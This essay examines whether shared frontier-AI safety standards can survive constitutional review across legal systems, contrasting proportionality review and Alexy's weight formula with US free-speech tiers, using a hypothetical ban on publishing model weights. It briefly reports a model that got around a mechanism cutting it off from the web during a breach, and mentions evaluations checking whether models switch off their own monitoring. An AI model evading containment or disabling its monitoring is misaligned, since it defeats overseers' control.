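# Can international AI safety standards work across legal systems with and without proportionality review?

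## Shared AI safety commitments and why constitutional courts matter to them

In June 2026 the European Union agreed to ban AI tools that undress people in photographs, and the ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Minnesota has a similar law, but a US federal appeals court suspended it on 2 October while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argues that the law restricts constitutionally protected speech, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

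Governments and AI companies have spent several years trying to agree on common safety rules for the most capable AI systems. A shared standard is a safety commitment that several jurisdictions adopt, whether as a pledge, a technical standard, a law or a treaty. It can gain legal force only through each country's own legal system, and in many countries a court can refuse to enforce a law that violates a constitutional right. Courts use different methods to decide whether a law does so. If those differences change the outcomes of cases, courts could uphold a rule in one country and refuse to enforce it in another, even if every government supports it.

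Most of these rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Because that level keeps changing, lawmakers usually approximate it by the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's law on frontier developers sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

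A safety framework is a developer's written policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. A typical framework names a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, sets the level of ability at which each becomes serious, and lists the safeguards the company will have in place before a model reaches that level. To find out how close a model is to these levels, the company runs model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might give the model access to a copy of a corporate network and record how far it breaks in, or compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model's help. Tendencies are harder to measure than abilities, but one method is to give the model an opportunity to switch off its own monitoring and record whether it does.

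Judicial review of legislation is the power of a court to test a statute against a higher law, usually a constitution, and to refuse to apply the statute if the two conflict. (In Britain, "judicial review" mostly refers to challenges to ministers and officials.) The US Supreme Court claimed the power in 1803, in *Marbury v. Madison*, and any American judge can now use it in an ordinary lawsuit. Germany and South Korea reserve it for a special constitutional court. The EU's Court of Justice can annul EU legislation, including the AI Act, if it violates the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. No British court can strike down an Act of Parliament. A judge who finds that an Act violates human rights can issue a declaration saying so, but the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. Where courts have the power, a challenge can affect a law long before a final ruling, because a judge can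 suspend the law while the case runs. In Minnesota, the courts have so far ruled only on suspension. The trial judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had sued late and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case. The appeals court then suspended it, without settling whether the law is constitutional.

### What governments and companies have agreed so far

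Shared commitments come in four strengths, and the weakest is a pledge by companies. At a summit that South Korea and Britain co-hosted in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories came from the United States, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China, a wider range than any national statute could have covered, but nobody had the job of checking whether they complied.

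The current American pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's word for AI). Its signatories are Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists its four practices: internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, a dedicated team to run those controls, an external auditor to verify them, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. Several of the companies already did much of this, but it has not always worked. Deutscher notes that OpenAI disclosed in August that the model behind a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had got around a mechanism meant to cut it off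 from the web.

The Accord had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place. Some of these commitments are less firm than they appear. The companies only "will aim to have" a board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

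The Accord also carries no penalty. Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* calls it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was weighing whether to turn the Accord into binding regulation. At the signing, however, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The Accord is strictly a national pledge, but it belongs in this inventory because the six companies sell the same models all over the world and other governments want much the same things from them.

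The next step up is technical standards, which expert committees write and companies follow because customers, insurers or regulators expect it. The two main global standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, in December 2023. The standard is voluntary, though a company can pay a certifier to confirm that it complies. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards for the AI Act that will carry more weight, because once the European Commission accepts one, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the Act. The drafting ran late, which was one reason the EU postponed some of the Act's duties in the same June 2026 law that contained the ban on undressing tools. The official aim was "to prevent legal uncertainty", according to the European Parliament's press release on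 the vote, *AI Act* (2026).

These standards deal mainly with how organisations manage AI and with risky uses such as hiring or medical devices. For frontier models, the relevant work happens in government AI institutes, which test models and develop testing methods. Nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes in 2024, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Members have run joint tests of the same models to see whether they get the same results. At first they often do not, because small choices about prompts and scoring affect the results. The network has published methods but no binding standard. Britain wants to go further, and its AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We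 need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Binding law is rarer. The main example is the EU's AI Act, because it applies in all 27 member states. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to comply, including which evaluations to run. Developers who don't sign the Code must still meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and France's Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine model developers who breach these requirements since August 2026. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also imposes risk-management duties on developers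 of the largest models.

Treaties are, at least formally, the strongest kind of shared commitment. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign. States must ratify the convention before it obliges them to carry it out, and it enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. It also leaves each state considerable choice about how to deal with private companies, which develop the frontier models.

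The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors. No text exists yet, and it is unclear whether the Compact would be a treaty or a declaration.

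Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that a shared AI safety commitment would need the United States and China. Even leaving politics aside, it is hard to put both countries under one document. American judges strike down statutes fairly often, while Chinese courts cannot strike down any. Courts in Britain, the sponsor, can criticise a statute but must still apply it.

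### The same text, the same duty, the same result

Harmonizing AI rules can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement about whether it is possible comes from confusing them.

Countries can share a text through a treaty, or through an ISO standard that national bodies adopt word for word. Agreement is easiest when the wording is vague, but vague wording lets each country do something different. For example, all G20 members could sign a statement about human control of AI without any of them changing a law.

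Jurisdictions can also share a duty while using different words for it. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. The EU's Code expects signatories to write one, give it to the regulator, and publish a summary where necessary. The documents look very different, but both ask developers to work out in advance how they will handle severe risks and to put it in writing. The Accord's outside auditors and the Compact's independent experts overlap in the same way.

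Or they can share a result, meaning that developers behave the same way in both places. This can happen without a shared law, since a company that writes one safety framework for California will probably use it everywhere to avoid writing a second. Adopting the same duty does not guarantee the same result, however. The EU and Minnesota both adopted roughly the same duty for makers of undressing tools in 2026, but in early December only the EU's was in force.

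Courts matter mainly to the second and third of these. Judges seldom stop a government from signing a text, but they can stop the duty from taking effect domestically. The result then depends on whether companies comply voluntarily.

### The argument

The case that constitutional differences will defeat shared AI safety standards goes like this:

1. Company pledges last only if domestic rules back them.
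2. Those domestic rules burden constitutional rights.
3. Courts in different countries judge such burdens by different tests.
4. Different tests give different results.

So harmonization fails wherever the results differ.

The claim that AI safety rules burden constitutional rights is plausible but open to dispute. A duty to publish a safety framework makes a company say something, which American lawyers call compelled speech. A US court that regards a model's output as speech is likely to see a rule requiring approval before release as a prior restraint, meaning an order that stops expression before publication. European companies can invoke a freedom to conduct a business. But a court might also decide that the right does not protect a particular activity, such as running a safety test in-house, and then there is no burden to judge.

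Broadly, courts that use proportionality review ask whether a limit on a right is suitable, necessary and worth the harm it does to that right. US courts use category-based review, in which the type of rule or speech determines how strictly the judge examines the limit. These tests differ on paper, but judges using them can still agree about nearly every case. The opening contrast between Minnesota's law and the EU's ban does not show whether the tests lead to different outcomes, because the appeals court has suspended Minnesota's law without a final decision and the EU's ban is only days old.

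Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the rules on which courts disagree. Those might be most of the rules a frontier safety regime needs, or only a few.

### Have the Seoul pledges lasted without law?

Only the first premise can already be tested against history. If voluntary pledges are kept without legal enforcement, governments could skip legislation, and constitutional courts would have very little to review.

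The Seoul commitments got companies to act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025. Most of the 12 had done so by the Paris summit, and several, including Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, published in the weeks around that deadline. No law anywhere required it at the time, as the EU's duties for model developers were six months away and California had not passed its act. It is hard to know how much the pledge contributed, since every company could see the EU rules coming, but the deadline and some public attention clearly had an effect. A few of the eight signatories that did not publish were no longer trying to build frontier models, so the eight are weaker evidence of failure than they appear.

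Keeping the promises proved harder. xAI brought a draft to Paris, missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, and published it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. That summer, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, which Google denied. Neither company faced any consequences beyond some bad press.

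The more serious slippage was in the promise to hold a model back. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had made the strongest promise of this kind, rewrote its framework and dropped its commitment to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Both companies could say that they had complied with the Seoul commitments, which let each signatory set and revise its own thresholds. This flexibility is a weakness because a company that expects its competitors to carry on has a reason to loosen its terms just when they become a burden, and nobody else has the power under a pledge to stop it.

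An earlier set of American pledges went much the same way. Seven companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and eight more joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges an "important bridge to government action." An executive order that October built on the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), and required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The pledges themselves remained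 in place, but no one in government followed up on them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the public conduct of the 16 companies that had signed by then, and they averaged just over half of the available points. Most scored zero on protecting the files that contain a trained model.

Part of what the companies promised in Seoul is now law in California. Since January 2026 the state has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must do so publicly, and it cannot drop the framework altogether. California's law does not include the promise not to release a model whose risks are too high, though the EU's Code contains a version of it.

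The first premise is too strong. A promise to publish something is easy to keep, and most of the companies that kept that promise did so about half a year before any statute applied to them. The promises that did not last were the harder ones, to hold a model back or to spend money on security that customers never see. The record since 2023 suggests that, without a legal requirement, companies keep these harder promises only about as long as it is convenient. This is a judgment rather than a finding, because the record covers just over three years and a few dozen companies.

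The British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is the reverse of the order the premise recommends. It could work for the Compact's provisions on openness. But for the guardrail about stepping in when a system goes wrong, somebody will eventually need the legal power to make a company stop, and a company facing such an order has good reason to go to court. Musk signed the White House Accord three days before his company won its court order against Minnesota's law.

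## Proportionality review

In most democracies outside the United States, a company that challenged such an order in court would get proportionality review. The court first decides whether the order limits a right at all, such as freedom of expression or the freedom to conduct a business. If it does, the government has to justify the limit, and the court checks the justification in four steps:

1. **Legitimate aim.** The measure pursues a goal that the constitution permits.
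2. **Suitability.** The measure contributes to that goal, at least a little.
3. **Necessity.** No alternative would serve the goal equally well and harm the right less.
4. **Balancing.** The good the measure does is worth the harm it does to the right.

A measure that fails any step is unconstitutional.

### The steps in legal texts and in cases

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets out the test in Article 52(1). According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52*, any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law and "respect the essence of those rights and freedoms". Limits are also "subject to the principle of proportionality" and lawful "only if they are necessary and genuinely meet objectives of general interest" or protect the rights of others. The article does not mention balancing, but the EU's Court of Justice treats it as part of "the principle of proportionality".

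A measure must respect the essence of a right as well as pass the four steps, and if it violates that essence, it fails whatever its justification. The Court of Justice rarely finds such a violation. It did in *Schrems I* (2015), when it struck down the decision that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States under a set of "safe harbour" principles. *Preserving the Essence of Fundamental Rights under Article 52(1) of the Charter* recounts that the decision had violated the "very essence" of the rights to private life and to effective judicial protection.

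Canada's constitution allows only "reasonable limits prescribed by law" that "can be demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". The Supreme Court set out a test for such limits in 1986, in the case of David Oakes, which concerned a drug law under which courts presumed that anyone caught with a narcotic meant to sell it, unless the accused proved otherwise. Bredt and Dodek (2001) quote Chief Justice Brian Dickson's test in *The Increasing Irrelevance of Section 1 of the Charter*. The objective must be "of sufficient importance to warrant overriding a constitutionally protected right or freedom". The means must be "rationally connected to the objective" and impair the right "as little as possible", and their effects must be in proportion to the objective. Canadian courts call suitability "rational connection" and necessity "minimal impairment".

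In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a drug law failed the rational connection test. The court accepted that fighting the drug trade was important enough to justify limiting a right, but found it irrational to infer from possession of a small amount of a narcotic that the person meant to sell it.

Few laws fail the suitability test, because almost any law helps its aim a little. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy describes one that did in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*. Germany required applicants for a falconry licence to pass a shooting exam, and the Constitutional Court could find no way in which shooting made anyone a better falconer. Alexy's example for the necessity test is a ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, which lawmakers feared shoppers would mistake for chocolate. A label would have protected shoppers just as well,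 so the ban was unconstitutional.

Balancing can rule out laws that pass every other step of proportionality review. In *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, Dieter Grimm (2007), a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, imagines a law that lets the police shoot someone dead if nothing else will stop that person from destroying property. Protecting property is a legitimate aim, shooting achieves it, and the law allows shooting only when no milder means would work. A court can say what is wrong with the law only by comparing a life with a piece of property.

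Courts that use the same proportionality test rely on different parts of it. Grimm found that most laws that fail the test in Canada fail on necessity, while the vast majority of those that fail in Germany fail on balancing. The Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* lists only one case, *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016), in which the Supreme Court found that a measure passed every other step but failed the final balancing. Grimm suspects that Canadian judges do their balancing at the necessity step because it looks less political there.

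### Where the test came from and where it went

Prussia's highest administrative court developed the proportionality test in the late nineteenth century to restrain the police when a statute gave them wide discretion. Germany's Constitutional Court opened in 1951 and soon began applying the same idea to statutes. It explained the method in detail in a 1958 ruling on pharmacies and extended it to all fundamental freedoms in 1963, although the German constitution does not mention proportionality. The EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg adopted the test in the 1970s, and Canada's Supreme Court followed in *Oakes*. Israel's Supreme Court adopted it in the 1990s, after the country enacted two Basic Laws on rights. South Africa's 1996 constitution has a limitation clause much like Canada's. South Korea's Constitutional Court uses the same four steps and derives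 them from a clause that permits limits on rights only when necessary. India's Supreme Court applied the full test in the 2010s, notably to the national biometric identity scheme. Courts in Colombia, Peru, Brazil and Mexico also use it, often citing Alexy, and British judges use it in human rights cases.

### How strictly courts apply it

The *Oakes* test seemed strict, but the Canadian court soon relaxed it. Later in 1986 the court upheld Ontario's Sunday closing law, and Dickson asked only whether the law impaired the right "as little as is reasonably possible". By Bredt and Dodek's count, the court struck down government action under this test in just 5 of 25 freedom of expression challenges between 1990 and 1999.

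The Court of Justice has a lenient and a strict version of the proportionality test. When the EU legislature makes complex economic or technical choices, the court usually overturns them only if they are "manifestly inappropriate" to their aim. In *Fedesa* (1990), drug makers argued that science did not support a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. The court declined to settle the scientific dispute and let the ban stand. *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) concerned a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of nearly everyone's communications for between six months and two years. Because the intrusion on privacy was so serious, the court said that the legislature had little discretion and that its own review would be strict, and it annulled the entire directive. According to *Fundamental Rights, General Principles of EU Law, and the Charter*, the court's scrutiny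 has become more intense since the Charter was introduced.

A lot depends on which right a company can invoke. A developer that objects to the cost of an AI rule would rely on the freedom to conduct a business, and the Court of Justice accepts a wide range of limits on that freedom. A developer that could show a serious restriction on expression or on its users' privacy would have better prospects against the same rule.

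Under the doctrine of the margin of appreciation, the European Court of Human Rights leaves national authorities some room to decide whether a limit on a right is necessary. The leading case is *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). British authorities had seized *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a guide for schoolchildren with a chapter on sex, although the book was on sale in much of Europe. The court found no violation, reasoning that states differ about morals and that national authorities are better placed to judge local needs, subject to its supervision. The margin is wide for morals and commercial regulation and narrow for political speech. It tends to shrink when most European states come to agree on a question.

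Proportionality review can produce different results for very similar laws. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland for keeping an animal welfare group's advertisement off television under a ban on political advertising. In 2013, in *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom*, it upheld a similar British ban by nine votes to eight. The majority gave weight to how thoroughly Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban. A government that wants its AI rules to survive the court's review would therefore benefit from having its parliament debate the alternatives on the record.

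German courts also vary the intensity of review. In the *Kalkar* case of 1978, the Constitutional Court ruled on a new kind of nuclear reactor whose risks nobody could yet measure. Grimm reports that the court refused to replace the legislature's judgment with its own, but told the legislature to watch the technology and amend the law if necessary. A year later the court set out three levels of review. Depending on the policy area, the available facts and the interests at stake, judges may check only whether the legislature's forecast is evidently wrong, check whether it is reasonable, or examine it closely themselves. In principle, then, a German court could defer to the legislature when it first regulates a poorly understood AI risk, and review the same law more closely some years later.

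A German law can also be unconstitutional because it does too little. Since 1975 the Constitutional Court has held that the state must protect fundamental rights against threats from private parties. Critics could in theory use this duty to challenge a weak AI law, though courts generally leave legislatures a lot of choice about how to protect people.

### Alexy's weight formula

Balancing is the vaguest of the steps, and Alexy has done the most to make it precise. His basic rule is that the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, turns this into a ratio:

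W = (Ii × Wi × Ri) / (Ij × Wj × Rj)

Here *i* stands for the right that the law limits and *j* for whatever the law protects, which may be another right or a public good such as health. The three quantities on each side are:

- **I**, the intensity of the harm. Ii is how badly the law interferes with the right. Ij is how badly the protected good would suffer without the law. A light harm counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4.
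- **W**, the abstract weight, meaning how important each principle is apart from the case at hand. It uses the same 1, 2, 4 scale. Life outweighs general freedom of action, for example, but many principles are equal, and then the weights cancel out.
- **R**, the reliability of the factual assumptions. Reliable assumptions count as 1, plausible ones as 1/2, and ones that are merely not evidently false as 1/4.

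If the result is above 1, the right prevails and the law is unconstitutional. If it is below 1, the law stands. If it is exactly 1, the two sides are tied, and the legislature may choose whether to enact the law.

Tobacco warnings are an easy case. The German court thought that requiring health warnings on cigarettes interfered only lightly with the companies' freedom to do business (1), while the health risks of smoking were grave (4), so the ratio is 1/4. A harder case concerned the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic army reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks, which the Constitutional Court regarded as a serious interference with free expression (4). "Born murderer" was a joke in a running series, so protecting the officer from it was of moderate importance at best (2). The ratio is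 at least 2, and the magazine won on that point. "Cripple" was a serious humiliation (4), so the two sides tied and the award for that insult stood.

The scale doubles at each grade because Alexy thinks that a right's resistance should grow faster than the intrusion. He also accepts that nobody can measure these things finely. The numbers stand for statements such as "the interference is serious", which a court has to defend with ordinary legal and moral arguments. No court decides cases this way, and *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues that his model fits the German court's rulings only in part, and fits worst when the court finds a statute unconstitutional. The formula still helps readers see which assumption a result depends on.

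### A ban on publishing model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take them back. Suppose a country forbids developers to publish the weights of any model that scores above a set threshold in evaluations of dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. Developers may still sell access to the model from their own servers. A company that gives its models away challenges the law, and the court accepts that publishing weights is an exercise of the company's rights.

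Preventing mass deaths is a legitimate aim. The ban's suitability is a little less clear, because it protects people less if anyone can download an equally dangerous foreign model. But in Germany a slight contribution to that aim is enough, and in Canada the government need only show that it is reasonable to suppose the measure may further it.

Necessity would take up most of the hearing. The company would propose milder measures: publishing after a delay, giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or removing dangerous material from the training data before publishing. The government would reply that a delay only postpones the harm and that vetted copies can leak. Filtering the training data is the company's best argument. If experiments showed that a filtered model stayed harmless even after determined retraining, a law requiring filtering would protect people as well as the ban does,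 and the ban would fail. The company could also name a narrower alternative more easily if the ban relied on computing power alone, because such a ban would catch harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

Suppose the ban survives the earlier tests and the court reaches balancing. The interference is moderate (Ii = 2), since the company can still sell access and describe its work. The harm the ban is meant to prevent is serious (Ij = 4). Both abstract weights are 1, and the effect on the company is certain (Ri = 1). The only value left to set is Rj, the reliability of the claim that publishing the model's weights would lead to that harm.

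- If the claim is merely not evidently false, the ratio is 2 / (4 × 1/4) = 2, and the right prevails.
- If the claim is plausible, it is 2 / (4 × 1/2) = 1, and the legislature may choose.
- If the claim is reliable, it is 2 / (4 × 1) = 0.5, and the law stands.

The middle result has a precedent in a 1994 ruling by the German court. It upheld the criminal ban on cannabis despite uncertain evidence about the drug's dangers, because it found the legislature's assumptions "maintainable", which Alexy scores as 1/2. He infers from the ruling that, even if the danger to public health was serious, the ban could stand only if it interfered with liberty no more than moderately. This gives the same scores as the release ban, with 2 for the interference, 4 for the danger and 1/2 for the evidence.

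Courts have no fixed rule for grading evidence about AI. Expert warnings and worked-out scenarios, with no tests behind them, might get 1/4. Evaluations in which novices with the model plan a dangerous procedure much better than novices without it might get 1/2. A real attack that depended on a published model, or repeated trials in which novices carried out the work in a laboratory, would come close to 1. As evidence accumulates, the same ban could therefore be unconstitutional in one year and valid a few years later, without any change to its text or to the test. A valid ban could also become unconstitutional if several years of published models produced no traceable harm. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) argues similarly that, under the EU's AI Act, new evidence such as data showing systematic bias can defeat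 a previously sound justification for using an AI system.

Legal systems also differ in how much proof they demand when science is unsettled. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the government must produce scientific evidence where it is available, but reason and logic may be enough when the science is inconclusive and nobody could develop better evidence. EU courts accept precautionary measures before a risk is fully proved. In *Pfizer* (2002), the EU's lower court upheld a ban on using an antibiotic in animal feed while scientists still disagreed about the danger to people, though it said a purely hypothetical risk is not enough. Both approaches would make it fairly easy for a government to get from 1/4 to 1/2, the step that saves the release ban.

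The judgment that the interference is moderate matters just as much as the evidence. Here is the ratio for each combination, with a serious harm on the other side:

| Interference with the right | Evidence not evidently false (1/4) | Evidence plausible (1/2) | Evidence reliable (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1: legislature may choose | 0.5: law stands | 0.25: law stands |
| Moderate (2) | 2: right prevails | 1: legislature may choose | 0.5: law stands |
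| Serious (4) | 4: right prevails | 2: right prevails | 1: legislature may choose |

A court that saw publishing weights as a central part of scientific freedom might call the interference serious. The ban would then need reliable evidence just to reach a tie. Two courts applying the same test to the same evidence could disagree solely because they rated the seriousness of the interference differently.

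A scale that stops at 4 also gives a pandemic that kills millions the same weight as any other serious harm, although the possibility of extreme harm is the main reason for frontier AI rules. Alexy offers a finer scale with nine grades from 1 to 256. (His example of the worst possible mismatch is life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub in the street, where liberty outweighs the reason for the punishment by 256 to 1.) On that scale, a mid-range moderate interference is 16 and the gravest harm is 256. If the evidence is merely not evidently false, the ratio is 16 / (256 × 1/4) = 0.25, and the ban stands. The same facts gave 2 on the short scale, so the right prevailed. Alexy says the reliability scale could be finer too, and if its lowest grade were 1/256, the right would prevail again, by 16 to 1. The formula makes the court's choice visible, but it doesn't determine how to weigh a tiny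 chance of catastrophe against a certain but moderate loss of freedom.

### The dispute over balancing

The oldest objection to proportionality review is that it weighs things with no common unit, such as a company's freedom to publish and the lives that a ban might save. The legal philosopher Francisco Urbina develops this objection in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017). Alexy answers that courts compare the constitutional importance of the two things, not the things themselves, and that anyone who denies this is possible must also deny that people can argue rationally about constitutions at all. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, answers in *Proportionality* (2012) that judges compare the extra benefit of a measure with the extra harm it does, rather than two whole values, and ask which matters more to society.

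Barak's point narrows the question about the release ban to whether the protection it adds over the best milder rule justifies stopping companies from publishing this kind of file. Nobody has to decide whether safety is worth more than freedom of expression. The narrower question is still hard, but people answer similar ones all the time, for instance when they set speed limits.

Urbina's second argument is harder to answer. If defenders say that balancing is not really measurement, only open moral reasoning about what is justified, then the law gives judges almost no guidance, and they decide as they think best. Jürgen Habermas similarly wrote that weighing happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy's balancing*, lists the powers that Alexy's method gives judges, including the power to choose which principles to weigh and how much weight each gets, and concludes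 that nothing in the method controls those powers. Alexy replies that the choice is not arbitrary, because each value in the formula stands for a claim that judges must defend in public. He is right about that, but a well-reasoned decision can still be very hard to predict, so the court's duty to explain itself does little to help a developer who wants to know whether the release ban will survive.

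Stavros Tsakyrakis argues in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009) that a right should protect a person even when overriding it would benefit others more, and that this protection disappears once courts balance the right as one interest among many. He criticizes a 1994 European Court of Human Rights ruling that let Austria seize a film to spare the feelings of Catholics in Tyrol, because he thinks the wish not to feel offended should never have been weighed. The law professor Mattias Kumm agrees that some reasons should not count, but argues that proportionality review can exclude them at the start, because a goal such as enforcing religious orthodoxy is not a legitimate aim. Alexy adds that a serious violation is hard to outweigh if each step up in seriousness doubles its weight. Some courts also exempt part of a right from balancing. The EU does this for the essence of rights,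 and Germany's Constitutional Court says the core of private life is exempt too. Alexy (2015) finds the German claim puzzling because it seems to let dignity win even against something weightier.

This objection is weaker against AI safety rules than against the Austrian seizure. The people a release ban protects have a right to life, so the case is a conflict between rights, and even a theory that takes rights very seriously needs a way to decide which of them gives way. The objection is stronger against rules that only spare people annoyance or protect an industry's reputation.

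Others object that proportionality review takes power from legislatures. Grégoire Webber argues in *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009) that a constitution leaves its rights unfinished and that settling their limits is part of a legislature's job, which it loses if every limit is provisional until a judge has weighed it. The German scholar Bernhard Schlink accepts balancing when courts review officials and lower courts, but not when they review statutes, because setting priorities is politics. Kumm answers that judges check only whether the government can give the person who bears the burden a justification that is at least reasonable, not whether the policy is the best one. He compares this to Socrates questioning the powerful in Athens. Alexy replies that the legislature decides when the two sides tie. Ties are common because each side has only three grades, and the release ban produces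 one at every level of interference.

Ralf Poscher, another German critic, suggests that courts could guarantee a minimum of each right instead of balancing. Courts could then still strike down the law about shooting people to save property. Alexy objects that this would also let a government seriously harm a right for a trivial reason, as long as the minimum survived. The change would make a large difference to the release ban. The company can still sell access to its model and write about it, so its minimum is probably safe. If so, a court would uphold the ban once it had passed the necessity step, even on the weakest grade of evidence.

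## Legal systems without proportionality review

If the company from the release-ban example sued in the United States, the court would not weigh the ban's benefits against the company's loss. The decision would depend on how the court classified model weights and the ban. In China, the company could not bring the case because courts cannot review statutes. Neither country's courts review statutes for proportionality, but only US courts could strike down a law that implements a shared standard.

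### How American courts decide a free speech case

The First Amendment to the US Constitution says that Congress "shall make no law" abridging the freedom of speech. Unlike the Canadian and EU charters, it has no clause explaining when a limit is acceptable. The Supreme Court has filled the gap with categories, and judges sort cases into them by asking a few questions in a fixed order.

The judge first asks whether the First Amendment applies to the activity at all, a question called coverage. Coverage doesn't guarantee protection, since a law can restrict a covered activity and still be valid. Kicking someone in the shins isn't speech, even if the person learns something from it. Some speech also gets little or no protection, such as true threats, fraud and incitement to imminent violence.

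If the First Amendment applies, the judge asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it treats speech differently because of its topic or message. A limit on loudspeaker volume is content-neutral. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), an Arizona town had set different size and time limits for political signs and for signs giving directions to events. The Supreme Court held that this was content-based because officials had to read a sign to know which limit applied.

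The answers determine the test:

- **Rational-basis review** applies to ordinary economic regulation and to most activities outside the First Amendment. A law passes if it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim. The government needs no evidence, and in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) the Supreme Court accepted "rational speculation" as enough. Courts long used this test even for limits on who could own broadcasters, according to LPE Project's *The TikTok Ban and the Limits of the First Amendment*.
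- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies mainly to content-neutral laws that burden speech. The government must have an important interest that has nothing to do with suppressing expression, and the law must not burden much more speech than it needs to. It doesn't have to be the mildest law that would work.
- **Strict scrutiny** applies to most content-based laws. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which usually means that no milder law would do the job.

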